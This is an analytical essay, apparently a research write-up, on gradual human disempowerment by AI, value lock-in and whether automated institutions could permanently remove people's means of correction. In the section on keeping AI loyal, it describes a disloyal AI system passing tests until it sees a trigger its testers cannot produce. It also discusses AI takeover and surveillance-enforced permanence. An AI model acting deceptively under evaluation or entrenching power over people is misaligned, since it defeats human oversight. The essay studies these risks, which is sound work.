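William MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows of, but he finds the term "lock-in" awkward. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he points out that the word suggests a state nobody can leave, which fits badly with cases he considers central, where rulers could change course at any time but never do. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and other lasting effects of history. He prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, that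 last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change how good the future is.

The definitions give different verdicts on some important cases:

| Definition | Rulers who could change course but never will | An outcome that was inevitable from the start | A society that has thought hard, is content and stays open to argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible to change | Unclear: it depends whose options count | Locked in | Not locked in |
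| A lasting fall in uncertainty | Locked in | Not locked in, since the uncertainty never fell | Locked in, if it is very unlikely to change its mind |
| Persistent path-dependence | Counts | Does not count | Counts, if history could easily have gone otherwise |

Finnveden and colleagues admit the weakness shown in the last column, which is that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision from a thoughtful consensus. The middle column could also mislead. If competition had made gradual disempowerment inevitable since the invention of computers, two of the definitions would not count it as lock-in, but it would be hardly less alarming.

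For judging gradual disempowerment, it makes sense to keep the emphasis on probability and drop the imagined observer. Lock-in is then a point after which some important feature of society that was previously open to change is very unlikely ever to change. This definition covers the stubborn rulers and doesn't require proof that change is impossible. But "ever" is a strong word. *Weak point in most important century* uses "lock-in" for arrangements that plausibly last billions of years, and most political changes that people call irreversible are far less lasting.

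### Degrees of irreversibility

Even official definitions differ on whether lost control can be regained. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compares two definitions that came out of large consultations. The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining it, but the definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI doesn't necessarily imply this.

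Stix and colleagues propose a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop. It runs from "deviation", which people can contain easily, through "bounded" loss of control to "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. They leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain. It would also be hard to place on their scale, which uses economic damage as a stand-in for both severity and persistence. A society undergoing relative disempowerment might have a booming economy and no damage to measure.

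A better way to grade irreversibility is to ask who could reverse the change, how quickly and with how much harm. These questions have to be answered together. If Orsland's minister hands the benefits system back to people at once, the agents predict eleven months of missed payments. If she spends six years training officials and running both systems side by side, perhaps nobody misses a payment. But she faces an election in four years, and her successor may cancel the programme. The change is therefore reversible over six years but not over four, and a forecast that leaves out the period could be right or wrong depending on how someone reads it.

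It matters just as much who can change the arrangement. Finnveden and colleagues note that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. That describes an ordinary constitution if those people are the voters, but if they are twelve shareholders, most people would say the public had lost control, even though the twelve could restore it tomorrow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists things that would show that people who delegate have kept control: effective decision rights, alternatives to the current system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. In year 14, Orsland has the decision rights on paper but no alternative ready.

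Some changes become harder to reverse over time. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government secures its power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on. The point of no return could then come long before anyone has the means to hold power forever. This could happen, but each step has to succeed. If each has a 90% chance, the government has only about a 35% chance of completing ten in a row, which would keep it in power for 10,230 years. A government that is very likely to survive the next step can still be unlikely to last, unless its risk of failure keeps shrinking.

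### If people are content, have they lost anything?

Suppose everyone in Orsland likes the new arrangement. The payments arrive, the hospitals are good, and hardly anyone wants the old ministries back. One could argue that nothing has gone wrong, and that people who complain about lost control are attached to something Orslanders no longer value. Many religious people believe that a being has unlimited power over them, and don't feel worse off for it. Luck (2025) argues in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by a friendly superintelligent AI might not be so bad.

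He is responding to *Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023), which draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's view, people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere arbitrarily in their choices, even if that power is never used. A pet is unfree in this sense even if its owner is kind. This answers the objection for readers who value this kind of freedom, but a reader who cares only about how well people's lives go can reject the premise.

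Another reply is that contentment is poor evidence when the institutions being judged can produce it. MacAskill expects that people in a dictatorship built with AGI would endorse the regime, because its rulers would have designed them to do so. It is easier to imagine a less extreme case, in which AI systems produce most of what Orslanders read and so influence what they want.

One way around this is to judge people's situation by their earlier goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) does this for a single person who takes advice from an AI system. Its index is

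D = V(alone) − E[V(with advice)],

where V(alone) is what the person could have attained without the AI, and E[V(with advice)] is what they can now expect to get. Both are valued by the goals the person had at the start. Someone who wanted to be a doctor, and whom the AI talked into spending all day on games, scores a loss even if they now love the games.

The method has a flaw when applied to whole societies, because people also change their minds for good reasons. An index based on people's wishes in year 1 would count every generation's new opinions as a loss. For example, most Swedish voters rejected driving on the right in 1955, so an index based on their wishes would count Sweden's switch in 1967 as a loss.

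A more reliable test is whether people could replace their AI institutions if they stopped being content with them. A contented society that could do so has delegated a lot of work, while one that could not has lost its protection if the institutions get worse or its members come to want something else. Both societies would give the same answers in an opinion poll, but a drill could distinguish them. For example, Orsland's parliament could pick one automated service at random each year and have people run it for a week.

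The objection does show that disempowerment need not be a catastrophe. Bales notes that some cases might even be desirable, such as a cruel dictator losing control of a society. A forecast can therefore settle whether people will lose control without settling whether they will be worse off.

### Three versions of the outcome

The table gives three versions of the claim, each with a date and a test. The thresholds are examples, and readers may prefer others.

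| Version | What has happened | Who could reverse it, at what cost and how fast | Observable test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, by 2035 | In at least one democracy, AI systems run a major public service that the government cannot take back within one term | That government and its successors, with about ten years of hiring and training | A government with the legal power to return the service to people sets out to do so, and four years later AI systems still make most of the decisions |
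| Middling, by 2060 | In countries that produce over half of the world's output, most people have little influence on the economy or the state | Several large states acting together, over decades and at the cost of a deep recession | Workers receive under 20% of national income in those countries, and under a tenth of the laws meant to return decisions to people take effect within five years |
| Strong, by 2100 | Everywhere, nobody outside a group of at most a few thousand people influences major decisions, and this is very unlikely ever to change | Nobody who wants to | Every attempt to restore wider human influence has failed for 30 years, and independent forecasters give later attempts less than a 1% chance |

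Orsland in year 20 meets the weak test, because its government tried to take back the benefits system and failed. It doesn't meet the other two, because events in one country of nine million people can't establish what has happened to half of the world economy. The strong test is the least satisfactory, because nobody in 2100 can observe that something will never change. They can only observe a long run of failed attempts and judge what it implies.

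The first two tests also depend on somebody trying. If no government ever tries to take a service back, the weak version will look false even in a country that has lost the ability to do so. Drills would help here too.

If all three versions had the same date, the strong one could not be more probable than the middling one, because it requires a wider and more lasting loss. With different dates it could be, because the strong version could come true by 2100 even if the middling one had not come true by 2060. A good result in 2060 would therefore be reassuring but not conclusive.

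Much of the available evidence bears on only one version. Klarna's change of course counts a little against the weak version, because the company took work back from AI. But Klarna, unlike Orsland's ministry, could hire from a labour market full of people who still had the skills. *Who's in Charge?* bears on that version only indirectly. It treats deference to AI as not necessarily harmful, and it distinguishes the disempowerment it found in conversations from the more permanent and structural kind.

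The share of national income that goes to workers is more relevant to the middling version. According to Kulveit and colleagues, it has stayed around 60% in the United States for over a century, so a fall to 40% would be striking. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money these systems spend without supervision. These figures would measure how much influence had moved to AI, but not whether people could get it back. The best evidence for that is what happens when governments or companies try to reclaim it.

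None of this bears much on the strong version. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues for an equally strong outcome, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by 2100, which could take the form of extinction. His argument is about building AI systems capable of disempowering humanity, so someone could accept it and still doubt that institutions nobody steers would lead to the same result. The strong version also requires a reason to think that any social arrangement could last indefinitely, which a century of wage data can't provide.

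## Checking that a permanent end state could exist

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* makes the most detailed case that a permanent end state could exist. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically possible to build an institution that pursues almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. The goal could be reverence for one religion, a ban on certain weapons, or a rule that people make all major decisions by vote.

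They describe their claims as mostly about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood", and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want such an institution. By feasibility they mean more than physical possibility, since they consider only AI that well-funded developers could reasonably be expected to build if those developers wanted stability.

The institution would have to store its goal without loss, build AI systems that pursue it, keep those systems from drifting away from it, and stop anyone else from interfering. The argument that it could stop interference relies on the assumption that it is already dominant, meaning that nobody can contest its military and economic power.

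### Why earlier regimes fell

People have tried to make their rule permanent before. In the 14th century BC, the pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, the sun disc. He named one of his monuments "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, the old religion gradually came back and many of his monuments were torn down. According to *Stable totalitarianism*, totalitarian regimes have all eventually fallen to outside forces, internal resistance or a drift in values. That slightly overstates the case, since one family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but 78 years of rule doesn't show that a regime can last forever.

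Finnveden and colleagues reply that regimes fell for particular reasons, which may not apply in future.

| Source of change | Past example | Why it might stop | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion or outside pressure | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a world war after 12 years | A world government has no foreign enemies | Somebody unites the world |
| Ageing and death | Soviet and Chinese policy changed when leaders died | AI systems don't age, and medicine may stop people from ageing | The systems keep the same goals |
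| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | Inventions run out, or none gives a weaker group enough of an advantage | One group is already far ahead |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup, or stand by while others do | Loyal AI systems replace the soldiers | The systems stay loyal and outnumber everyone else |

The evidence is mixed on how much rulers' deaths matter. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Both could be right. Stalin and Mao died in office, but most dictators lose power some other way before old age kills them, so immortality alone would not make a typical dictatorship last.

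AI would make the biggest difference to rebellion. In *Will tech help totalitarians?*, the economist Robin Hanson (2021) explains that governments fall when a large enough share of the local potential military power coordinates against them. Totalitarian governments therefore use spies, schools and the news media to keep people from telling each other that they would rebel. If loyal machines held nearly all the military power, people would have little chance of overthrowing the government even if they could coordinate.

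Outside pressure can also change a country without an invasion. Caplan thinks Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A country that wanted to stay the same forever would have to guard against the influence of every other country, including friendly ones. Every source of change in the table except death stops only if somebody is already dominant.

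### Storing a goal without losing any of it

Written instructions leave a lot out. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral problem that modern technology created, and they didn't record enough of their views for anyone to work out the answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing a mind instead, either a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AGI that has spent a long time learning how the founders would judge difficult cases. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares consulting such a mind to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the American constitution.

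Digital information lasts as long as somebody corrects the errors in it. The simplest method is to keep several copies and trust the majority. Suppose an institution keeps five independent copies of its goal, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given century. The majority fails only if at least three copies go wrong in the same century. There are ten ways to choose three copies out of five, so the probability is

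10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001,

or about one in 100,000. If the institution replaces bad copies at the end of each century, it has about a 9% chance of losing the goal within a million years. With eleven copies, the chance of failure in a century falls to about one in two billion, and the chance over a million years to about four in a million.

Error-correcting codes protect data using far less storage than whole copies do. Computers can also guard against errors in calculation by running each step several times on different hardware and passing on the most common result. For a computation with w steps, the extra hardware needed to hold the error rate constant grows only in proportion to log w, so even enormous computations remain feasible.

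All of these figures depend on the copies failing independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance per century that something, such as a faulty update, corrupts every copy at once. The majority would then fail about once in 1,000 centuries rather than once in 100,000. Adding copies would not reduce this shared risk, and failure within a million years would be almost certain.

Independence is a fair assumption for small hardware faults, but Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for larger events, such as a meteor hitting a computer. Keeping copies on different continents protects against a meteor, but not against a design flaw that all the copies share or a hacker who can reach all of them. If the copies are minds, the same argument may also sway them all. The method is therefore very good at preserving a file, but less good at preserving how a mind will act on it.

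### Keeping the AI loyal

Nobody has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would need to solve only an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution wouldn't have to control anything much cleverer than its own staff. Its AI systems could be slow and expensive, because it could ban the competition. The systems also wouldn't need to share its founders' values exactly, since a ruler might well prefer one imperfect handover to a new one in every generation.

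The institution could also test its systems in thousands of simulated crises. But a disloyal system could behave well until it saw something easy to recognise that its testers could not produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor. To catch it, the institution would have to read the system's internal workings or supervise it whenever something unprecedented appeared.

A loyal system might also change later. People's values shift with age, hunger, social pressure and new arguments. Developers could leave most of these influences out of an AI system, but it would still have to learn about the world. If its goals are mixed up with everything else it knows, as human goals seem to be, learning could alter them. Suppose Orsland's founders had told an AI to protect "citizens", and centuries later people begin copying their minds into computers. The wording of the instruction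 hasn't changed, so there is no error to correct, but it no longer settles what the AI should do, because it doesn't say whether a copy is a citizen.

For hard cases like this, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know and ask for a ruling. It could also reset its everyday systems often, or let many systems with different experiences vote. A vote cancels out random drift, but not drift that pushes every voter the same way. The most cautious institution could forbid its systems to consider certain questions, or halt philosophy and new technology altogether. That would probably work if the society had no rivals, but a society that stops inventing will eventually lose to a rival that doesn't.

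Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, though they admit they can't identify and exclude every possible source of it. Their estimate seems reasonable for an institution willing to stagnate, but somewhat too high for one that keeps learning.

The possibility that AI values will drift is a serious objection to the idea of an everlasting constitution, but a much weaker objection to the idea that people could permanently lose control. *AGI and Lock-in* is about whether particular values could last, whereas a permanent loss of control requires only that people never get their influence back. If Orsland's agents adopted new goals every century, Orslanders would not regain control of the budget unless one of those goals involved returning it, or the agents came into conflict and some of them needed human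 allies. Failing to align AI in the first place wouldn't help people either. Finnveden and colleagues expect that this would more probably leave misaligned AI systems in charge than let life go on as usual.

### Holding off everyone else

Natural disasters would rarely threaten a dominant institution that kept copies of everything it needed around the world. Ord estimates the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about one in 10,000 per century, and machines would be hardier than people. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did most of its worldwide damage by filling the air with dust, which blocked the sunlight plants needed and left animals without food. Machines with nuclear power, or enough stored energy for a few years, could survive until the air cleared.

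People might be more troublesome, but the institution could assign an AI system to watch each of them. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, around six times world output. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. After a hundredfold fall, the surveillance would cost $7 trillion a year, about 6% of today's output, and a world with AGI would probably be much richer.

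Finnveden and colleagues doubt that such extreme surveillance would be necessary. The institution might only need to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving for parts of space it doesn't control. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a hack, like a faulty update, could do worldwide damage in a world with one centre of power.

If such an institution let voters change its policies, its permanence would protect human control.

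The authors are most confident about storing the goal and holding off rivals, which they say "seem solid", and less sure about aligning AI and preventing drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could stagnate. Lasting a trillion years would also require space travel, no unwelcome surprises from physics and no powerful aliens. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year stable society is more likely than not to be possible, and that its feasibility deserves a credence of at least 20%. The 20% refers to whether such a society could exist, not whether it will.

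### Other ways to make power last

MacAskill adds several mechanisms. Some would give people more control over the future:

- **Immortality.** He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designing the next generation.** If people could choose their successors' values, they would end a turnover that may have driven much of humanity's moral progress.
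- **Self-modification.** A zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence would ever shake his faith.

Other developments would remove disruptions. Once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent, new technology will no longer upset the balance of power. Two countries could build AI systems that enforce a treaty on both indefinitely. Defending territory could also become much easier than conquering it (defence-dominance). If that held for star systems, whoever settled one first could keep it.

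The example of copying Stalin has little to do with a gradual loss of control, because it requires a dictator. Designing the next generation is more relevant, because millions of parents and companies could do it without anyone being in charge. Defence-dominance doesn't require a single ruler either, but castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage. A permanent advantage would preserve whatever distribution of power existed when it began, so if people still controlled their governments then, it would help them keep that control.

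Finnveden and colleagues also think stability might need little deliberate effort. Values could settle by default if there was nothing left to invent, people no longer died, AI was easy to align with any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage. They call this combination "not very unlikely", but don't estimate its probability.

### Lock-in escape velocity

An institution could start with only enough stability to last a few decades, then use that time to develop more stable AI and decide what it wanted to make permanent. MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" is the same idea applied to a government that uses each period in power to secure a longer one. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) adds that bad forms of lock-in could come about gradually, even if no one starts with a grand plan. If so, a slow drift might become permanent through escape velocity.

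Whether it does depends on how the risks change. In the earlier example, a government's spells in power last 10, 20, 40 years and so on, each with a 10% risk that it falls. Its chance of surviving n spells is 0.9ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the government eventually falls, but this can take a long time. Just over half of such governments would be gone after 1,270 years, but about one in six would last more than a million.

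In this example the risk per year is already falling by half from one spell to the next, because the same 10% is spread over twice as many years. To have any chance of lasting forever, the government has to do better. Suppose the risk per spell halves as well, from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Its chance of surviving every spell is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

So it has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. Most of the danger comes early, since the chance of falling is about 17% in the first three spells and about 19% over all time.

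More generally, let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risks in successive spells, each below 1 and each assuming that the government has survived so far. Its chance of lasting forever is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…, which is above zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite. In the halving example, the risks add up to 20%, so the government could last forever. But risks can shrink towards zero and still have an infinite sum. If the risk in the nth spell is 10% divided by n, giving 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, the sum grows without limit and the government eventually falls.

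This condition is demanding because it applies to all risks together. A single danger with a constant chance per year, however small, makes the sum of the yearly chances infinite. Strictly, nothing can meet the condition, because usable energy will eventually run out. But that eventual end would matter little to people who had lost control for a million years.

In MacAskill's description, the risks fall because rulers use their time to prepare for threats, but he gives no reason why they would fall fast enough. The longer the rulers stay in power, the more time there is for something nobody prepared for to happen, or for them or their successors to change their minds. Jacob Watts pointed out in a comment on MacAskill's post that the example holds the government's motives constant. Motives do change in a hopeful example from the same post, where a country pauses its most advanced AI development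 for a month and its leaders, after using the month to think, decide that they need longer. If a month of reflection can change the minds of people in power, a thousand years of it might too.

### Would competition ever stop?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in most important century*, he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and says he is far from confident in his thinking. He expects technology could remove most sources of change, including death, natural events and the difficulty of tracking a whole society. His main doubt is about competition, because even a government with complete control of its own people can still be attacked by another.

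He can think of three ways that could end. The first developer of AI that automates science might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of several centuries of progress. The major powers might divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might prove easier to defend than to attack.

If competition continues, the future may still be fairly predictable. Karnofsky suggests that the most ambitious, productive and aggressive digital beings could end up populating most of the galaxy. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition pushes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. He thinks this happened when agriculture arose. In his model, a world government, strong coordination between states or a strong defensive advantage could each in principle prevent such a future.

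People could therefore stay out of power even if nobody has locked anything in, as long as organisations that rely on people keep losing to those that don't, as Orsland's companies did when they were slow to automate. But the case for permanence is weaker here than for a dominant institution, because it assumes that relying on people would remain a handicap under every later technology and in every later alliance. None of these arguments shows that it would.

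Hanson made a more general criticism in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a 2022 review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. He argues that immortality is not enough for either stable values or a takeover. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but programs gradually stop working well as they and the systems around them change, which programmers call rot.

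The comparison with cities and nations doesn't settle the question, because an AI institution could restore its founders from a backup and ask them what they wanted, which no city has been able to do. Software is a better comparison. A program restored from a backup is exactly the same as before, but it may still fail because the systems around it have changed. An AI institution could protect itself from this by keeping its surroundings from changing, but only if it was already dominant.

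Hanson finds only one scenario in the book, Bostrom's sudden takeover, that seems even remotely capable of making anyone dominant, and he doubts it will happen. MacAskill has since given a fuller answer in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, which argues that AI could speed up AI research so much that a small lead would give one country or alliance a decisive advantage. METR's measurements make very fast progress more believable than it was in 2022, but fast progress doesn't put anyone ahead if their rivals are advancing just as quickly.

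Hanson also warns that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, even for good reasons, might itself lock values in. A world regulator set up to stop gradual disempowerment would need the strength to enforce its rules everywhere, and somebody might later use that strength to keep people out of power.

### How would a gradual drift produce dominance?

The feasibility argument assumes a starting position that Orsland never reaches. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up an institution and give it the means to defend itself. MacAskill's example of escape velocity begins with a world government. An AI that suddenly outclassed humanity could seize a position like that, but the gradual scenario involves no sudden takeover.

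Even in year 20, none of Orsland's automated ministries and companies commands an army or can stop a neighbouring country from keeping its human officials. The companies still compete with each other. Orsland's people have lost much of their power, but nothing in Orsland has the power assumed in the argument.

A slow process might still lead to a permanent end state. One highly automated country could grow faster than the others for decades until they had to accept its terms. Or governments tired of competing could hand enforcement of a treaty to AI systems that they could no longer overrule. In both cases the final step would be a transfer of military power, which other countries would have good reason to resist.

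In the version closest to the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, there is no single winner. AI-run companies and ministries would together come to hold more power than people, and each would defend the arrangement for its own reasons. They would need to dominate only people, not one another. However, *AGI and Lock-in* relies on a very large number of AI systems that share one goal, and rival institutions don't share one. Any of them might give people back some power if it could gain by doing so, for example because it needed their votes, money or work. Whether rival institutions could keep people out of power permanently therefore depends on how much they would still need from people.

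## Checking whether gradual replacement would remove the means of correction

An institution that needs people has a reason to treat them well, even if no law requires it to. Kulveit and colleagues think this explains much of why economies, states and cultures serve human interests today, and they expect AI to remove that reason. People's leverage is the influence they have because an institution needs their work, taxes, obedience or attention. It doesn't depend on elections, since even an unelected king has to pay his soldiers to keep them.

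Suppose Orsland's dockworkers demand a pay rise that would cost the port $20 million a year. In year 1 a strike stops the port and costs it $5 million a day, so after four days the strike has cost as much as a year of higher wages. By year 12 the port is automated and a strike costs it only $100,000 a day, so the dockworkers would have to stay out for 200 days to do the same damage. They still have the legal right to strike, but striking gives them much less bargaining power.

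This matters for correction because people fall back on leverage when other methods fail. A government that ignores a court or an election result may still back down when workers hold a general strike or soldiers refuse its orders.

### What institutions need from people

Firms need workers, who can influence them by bargaining, quitting or striking. They also need customers, so they make things that people want to buy. AI replaces the work directly, but it affects spending more slowly, because people without wages can still spend savings, dividends or state payments. However, an economy can grow without household customers if automated firms mostly sell chips, electricity and machinery to one another. Orsland's chip makers could then ignore what Orslanders want, even though its grocers would still need to sell food they like.

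Taxes have given people leverage over states for centuries. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed money for a war against the Scots. Modern states also gain from schools and hospitals, since educated and healthy workers pay more tax. Once most of Orsland's revenue comes from automated companies, a finance minister who wants to protect the budget has more reason to worry about those companies moving abroad than about workers' health.

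Rulers also need people to carry out their orders. When hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Civil servants can resist in milder ways, such as delaying an order or leaking it to a newspaper. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders too, but whoever controls the training would decide which orders the systems refuse.

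People's contribution to culture is harder to measure. They write the songs, news and sermons, and they also have to live by the ideas that spread, which has limited the kinds of culture that survive. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in the nineteenth-century United States and have almost none today. If AI systems produce and pass on most of a culture, its ideas can spread even when they are bad for the people who hold them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson disputes much of the argument but thinks this point is right.

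Besides leverage, people have legal rights, which can evidently protect even a group whose work nobody needs. Retired people do little paid work, yet most rich democracies spend more on pensions than on schools. Pensioners can vote, and younger voters expect to grow old. But pensioners live among working people who would object if the payments stopped, and full automation would leave no working people to object.

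### How a loss in one area spreads

If people lost influence only in the economy, they could use the state to get it back, for example by taxing automated companies. But Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence over the economy, the law and public opinion to reinforce one another. Companies would use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which would in turn make it easier to automate more.

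How much this matters depends on the strength of the links. Suppose that each point of economic influence people lose costs them 0.5 points of political influence, because companies now lobby better than households do. Each point of political influence they lose costs them 0.6 points of economic influence, because the government writes tax law to suit the companies. One trip round the loop turns a loss of 1 point into a further loss of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, the next trip adds 0.09, and the total economic loss is

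1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43 points.

The loop makes the damage 43% worse and then dies out. If the two figures were 1.2 and 0.9, their product would be 1.08, and the loss would keep growing until people had little left to lose. The loss therefore keeps growing only if the economy, the state and culture affect one another strongly enough for the product to exceed 1. Nobody has measured that product for any country.

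Davidson also asks why three domains that start out serving people wouldn't keep each other doing so. For example, voters can tax companies, and readers can pay for independent newspapers. Such correction would probably work if AI disturbed one domain at a time. The case for disempowerment relies on AI weakening people's position in all three at roughly the same time, so that none still serves people well enough to correct the others.

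Repairs can also create new weaknesses, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifted burdens. If wages disappear, the government can tax automated companies and pay everyone an income. This solves the immediate problem, but people then depend for their living on a state that no longer relies on them for revenue. To protect themselves from the state, they have to rely more on courts, journalists and public opinion, which AI may also be weakening.

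### Governments that can live without taxes

Governments that sell oil provide a partial test of the claim that states serve people because they need people's taxes. Such a government can pay its soldiers and officials while taxing its citizens very little. If taxes give people leverage, these governments should be less accountable than others.

Ross's review of the research, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some types of corruption. But simple comparisons between oil states and other countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia might have remained an absolute monarchy without oil. And a dictator who ruins every other industry makes his country depend on oil, so bad government can cause the dependence rather than result from it. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) describes research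 by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte, who found that conflict and poor institutions lead to dependence on resources, and that countries with abundant resources tend to have better institutions and faster growth.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid these problems by following countries over time. According to Andersen and Ross, the study used new data on resource wealth from 1800 to 2006 and controlled for country fixed effects, which means it compared each country with itself in other years so that permanent features such as geography couldn't produce the result. Haber and Menaldo found no evidence that resources hold democracy back.

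Andersen and Ross replied that the period matters. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Many governments then nationalised the industry and collected the money themselves. Andersen and Ross found in Haber and Menaldo's data that oil became an obstacle to democratic transitions after this change. The leverage mechanism predicts that pattern, because oil makes a government less dependent on taxpayers only if the government gets the revenue. Still, an effect that appears in only the last few decades of a 200-year dataset deserves less confidence than one that holds throughout.

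Even if Ross is right, his finding is mainly about autocracies that stay autocratic, and Orsland starts as a democracy. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it still is. The Gulf monarchies have given their citizens generous benefits and little say in government, which resembles relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

Oil also removes only one kind of leverage. Norwegians kept their jobs and went on paying income tax, while an automated Orsland would need neither its citizens' work nor their taxes. The research gives modest support to the tax link in autocracies, but little reason to expect that losing this link alone would end an established democracy. No country has yet lost all the links together.

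### Software instead of police officers

The evidence on obedience comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when local governments respond to protests by buying facial-recognition software. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts. Places that had unrest bought more facial recognition for their police in the next quarter, along with more high-resolution cameras.

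It was harder to find out whether the software worked. Police buy most where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places might make the software look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues instead studied weather that makes people more likely to protest, since it does not depend on what the police have bought. Such weather led to less unrest where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other government departments made no such difference, which suggests that the policing software itself mattered, and not merely the wealth of the places that could afford it.

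Police agencies that bought more of this AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. A government that needs fewer officers has fewer people who might refuse an order, so this is the kind of replacement the leverage argument describes.

The purchases also improved the technology. Within two years of its first contract from an area with recent unrest, a company was producing about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. This is a positive feedback loop in which unrest leads to purchases, purchases pay for better software, and better software makes unrest easier to suppress.

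Beraja and colleagues say they don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability yet. Their study covers one autocracy that already had a large police force. It shows that AI can make protest less common, but not that people can no longer force a change of policy. In 2022, after the period they studied, protests against China's COVID-19 restrictions spread to many cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. The protests were not the only reason, but facial recognition had evidently not made protest impossible.

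### Can AI change what people want?

People can't use culture to correct an institution if the institution decides what they think. Experiments on persuasion give some evidence of how close AI systems are to doing this.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In most of them, the persuader tried to change someone's view on a British policy question. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, canvassers from a fundraising firm and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many later returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them.

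| Persuader | Average shift in views, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The shifts are measured relative to a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. Most of the gap seems to come from speed. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and began almost immediately, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true, and people were very bad at noticing which claims were false.

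AI could also persuade people to donate money. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity for years. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) likewise found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading models are more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

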